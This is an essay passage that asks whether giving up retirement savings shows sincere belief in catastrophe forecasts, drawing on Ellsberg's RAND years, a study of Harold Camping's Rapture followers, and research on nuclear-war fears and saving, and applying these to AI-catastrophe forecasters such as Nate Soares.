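Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked around the end of the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. At the time, Washington thought it was falling behind the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2026), in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*, quotes Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* on those years. Ellsberg had just gained access to Air Force intelligence estimates, and he could not believe that the world would escape nuclear war for long. He and Alain Enthoven, the two youngest members of their department, declined RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. Neither thought "we had a chance of collecting on it".

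Ellsberg died in June 2023 at age 92 (Brangan and Heddle, *A Planetarian Hero Passes*). He had lived about 27 years past the usual retirement age.

There is no reason to doubt that the two men were sincere. They were also better informed than almost anyone outside government, yet the war they expected did not come. Their case shows that an expert can sincerely believe a forecast, give up a pension because of it, and still be wrong.

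The failure does not prove that their fear was unreasonable. If the true risk of nuclear war in their working lives had been 50%, they would still have had an even chance of reaching retirement. The failure counts more heavily against someone who was nearly certain, as Ellsberg seems to have been, than against someone who thought war was slightly more likely than not. Old predictions of human extinction are also a biased track record, because nobody would be around to look back on a correct one.

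RAND attracted religious comparisons too, including from Ellsberg, who imagined that he and his colleagues shared a brotherhood like that of a religious order. A review of the book in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, took up the phrase "secular priesthood" and added a financial motive: "Armageddon was their obsession and also their meal ticket." The reviewer argued that if the threat of war had gone away, their jobs would have too. One could say the same of anyone paid to worry about AI. But although a financial interest in the threat would give an analyst a reason to exaggerate it in public, it wouldn't obviously explain why they would turn down a pension.

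Nielsen was reminded of present-day AI companies, particularly Anthropic, and joked that Anthropic might abolish its retirement benefits so that employees could show their faith in a coming "universal high income". Musk doesn't save because he expects such an income, which is nearly the opposite of Soares's reason. The lack of a pension therefore doesn't show which of the two futures a person expects.

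### Offering money to people who expected the Rapture

Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, predicted that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. God would take the saved to Heaven, and everyone else would suffer on Earth for five months until God destroyed it. Money would be useless to both groups after 21 May, which gave four economists a way to test whether his followers sincerely believed him.

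For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues recruited followers outside Camping's Bible study on two Sundays shortly before the date. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists outside a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ's return but do not claim to know when.

Each participant looked at 50 amounts between $1 and $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew one of the 50 amounts at random. If the participant had circled that amount, the participant received a cheque for it, payable in four weeks. Otherwise, the participant received a cheque for $5 straight away. Circling an amount mattered only if that amount was drawn, so nobody could gain by misstating their preferences. Participants also chose in private,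 which removed most of the reason to choose amounts just to impress fellow believers.

The typical Adventist would give up $5 that day for $7 later. Of the 23 Camping followers in the analysis, 22 preferred the $5 to any later amount on offer, up to $500. The other would wait for $200.

To estimate how sure the followers were, the economists treated the Adventists' choices as ordinary impatience. An Adventist who valued $7 in four weeks the same as $5 now was valuing a future dollar at 5/7 of a present one. If *p* is a follower's probability that life will go on as normal, a follower for whom $500 later is worth no more than $5 now has

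5 = (5/7) × *p* × 500, so *p* = 0.014.

The typical follower was therefore at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture. The calculation assumes that people care only about the average payout. Someone who dislikes risk would have to be even more certain to make the same choice.

Few forecasters of an AI catastrophe go that far. Impatience aside, someone who put the chance of the Rapture at 55% would have accepted anything above about $11, and even someone who was 95% sure would have accepted anything above $100. Unless Soares's "more than 50%" meant very close to 100%, he would have accepted many amounts that Camping's followers refused.

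The study was small, and about half of the people approached dropped out after reading the consent form. Some thought taking part was too much like gambling or working on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may be missing. The stakes were also low. If the choice counted, someone willing to take any amount above $5 could expect $79 on average, so a follower with a 50% chance of having the choice count gave up about $37 by refusing. Augenblick and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and another with only a 6% chance. Research ethics rules prevented them from offering much larger sums, so the study did not test whether the followers would have turned down $500,000.

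Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) concluded, "It seems Millennarian cults really mean it." If that is right, evidence that Soares is sincere cannot rebut the cult charge against him, because cult members may be sincere too.

Whether Camping's following was a cult is less obvious. The economists found the people they met quite normal, and said the group had remarkably little social cohesion. The followers' response to the failed prediction is more telling. The economists collected 1,538 posts from the followers' online forum, covering a month on either side of the date. Two hours after the Rapture was due, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay proposing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, somebody pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. The revisions continued until 23 May,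 when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

A preacher's following and two analysts are unusual cases. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod examined whether fear of catastrophe had affected saving across the United States. He added a measure of how threatening nuclear war seemed to a standard statistical model of how much Americans save. One measure was the "doomsday clock" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which the editors set closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown, and another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. On every measure, private saving was lower when the threat seemed greater, and the effect was large.

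Slemrod did not regard this as conclusive. Many other things change over four decades, and some could have affected both saving and the clock. The clock also reflects the opinion of a few editors. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed surveys and experiments and concluded that ordinary people's beliefs about nuclear war had changed little since 1945. If the public hardly noticed what alarmed the editors, it is hard to see how the clock's movements could have changed how much people saved.

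A later study, Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1992), avoided this difficulty by using telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less, relative to what they were already saving. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 1993.

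The psychological adjustments matter because a generally gloomy person might both expect a war and neglect their savings, though the adjustments may not have captured everything. The survey cannot show that the fear caused the low saving, and it relies on people describing their own finances accurately. It is still much closer to Soares's case than the clock is, because it links each person's expectations to their own saving.

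Russett and Slemrod also cite Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983, and 29% by 1989, put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. This is a milder forecast than Soares's, since a world war need not kill everyone, but about half the country held it in 1983, and nobody would call half the country a cult. If some of those people also saved less, as the 1990 surveys suggest, they did so without a leader or a movement telling them to.

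### How much the choice reveals about belief

A simple calculation shows how far not saving should change an observer's mind:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (share of sincere people who do not save / share of insincere people who do not save).

Suppose an observer initially thinks someone is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about an AI catastrophe. If 30% of sincere people save nothing, and 20% of insincere people save nothing for unrelated reasons, learning that this person saves nothing raises the chance of sincerity from 50% to 60%. Learning that the person does save lowers it only to about 47%. These percentages are invented, but neither share can be close to zero or one. Several forum users who fear an AI catastrophe still pay into pensions, and Fortune (2026), reporting on Musk's forecast, noted that surveys consistently find many Americans have little or nothing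 saved for retirement.

Soares also gave his reason, which rules out ordinary neglect if he was being truthful. But the public has only his word, since outsiders can't see his account. Someone who secretly expected to live to 80 would lose a lot of money by actually giving up a pension, but could falsely claim to have done so without losing any. Even someone telling the truth may be sacrificing little, if they have other money or expect a state pension.

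Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made a more visible sacrifice. He resigned in September 2026 and warned on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity by about 2030. According to Axios, he had also given up his Anthropic shares. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised him for leaving important questions unanswered but approved of his giving up the shares. The writer took this as proof that he was backing his words with his own money, and noted that it protected him from the charge of profiting from the company.

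A visible sacrifice may not show sincere belief, since people can make one to impress others. The Camping experiment avoided this problem by letting the researchers, but not the other believers, see each choice. If Soares went without saving for years before telling a reporter, he can hardly have done it for publicity, but the only evidence for those years is his own account. His career is better evidence because other people could see it. Gioino reports that he left Google for MIRI in 2014, eleven years before his book with Yudkowsky came out.

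None of this bears directly on whether Soares is right. An informed person's opinion may be some evidence about AI, but once it is clear that he holds that opinion, whether he saves for retirement adds no further evidence.

### What would distinguish a cult

People usually judge whether a group is a cult by whether its members can question its beliefs, what happens to those who do, and how the group treats outside evidence. Whether a group is a cult is therefore a separate question from whether it is right about AI.

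How people revise a forecast is one piece of evidence about whether a group is a cult. Camping's followers moved the date after each deadline passed, always by just enough to save the prophecy. Two people who helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, told Wong in August 2025 that they now expected superintelligence later than they had written. They changed their minds well before any deadline arrived, which looks more like ordinary forecasting.

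Soares's own forecast is harder to test. If everyone is alive in 2036, that will count against it, though not decisively if he meant 55%. If governments halt the most dangerous work, as he wants, his claim about what a superintelligence would do will remain untested. Believers could then credit the warnings and sceptics could say there was never any danger, as with any warning that people act on. In the LessWrong discussion that Annapurna started, Ustice compared AI to the Y2K computer bug, which Ustice thought would have caused serious trouble if engineers had not fixed it.

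Unlike a forecast, Camping's doctrine also punished doubt. Augenblick and colleagues assume in their model that only complete faith earns a place in Heaven, so a person gains nothing by moving from 60% belief to 90%. The model therefore predicts that people will either believe completely or keep their original estimate. AI forecasters give probabilities across the whole range, and nobody promises them that a higher estimate will save them.

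Members of the wider community disagree openly, including about whether to stop saving, and they do not always follow their leaders' advice. Shortly before resigning, Coxon contacted Soares, who advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead. Coxon quit anyway, and Soares told Thompson, "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice." It was easy for Soares to be relaxed about this, though, because the resignation had brought his cause so much attention.

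Open argument on a public forum doesn't show what it is like to disagree inside a particular organisation. The story of the London workplace where nobody took more than the minimum pension would be more worrying if a colleague who saved normally had been ridiculed or pressured to stop, but the man who told it mentioned nothing like that.
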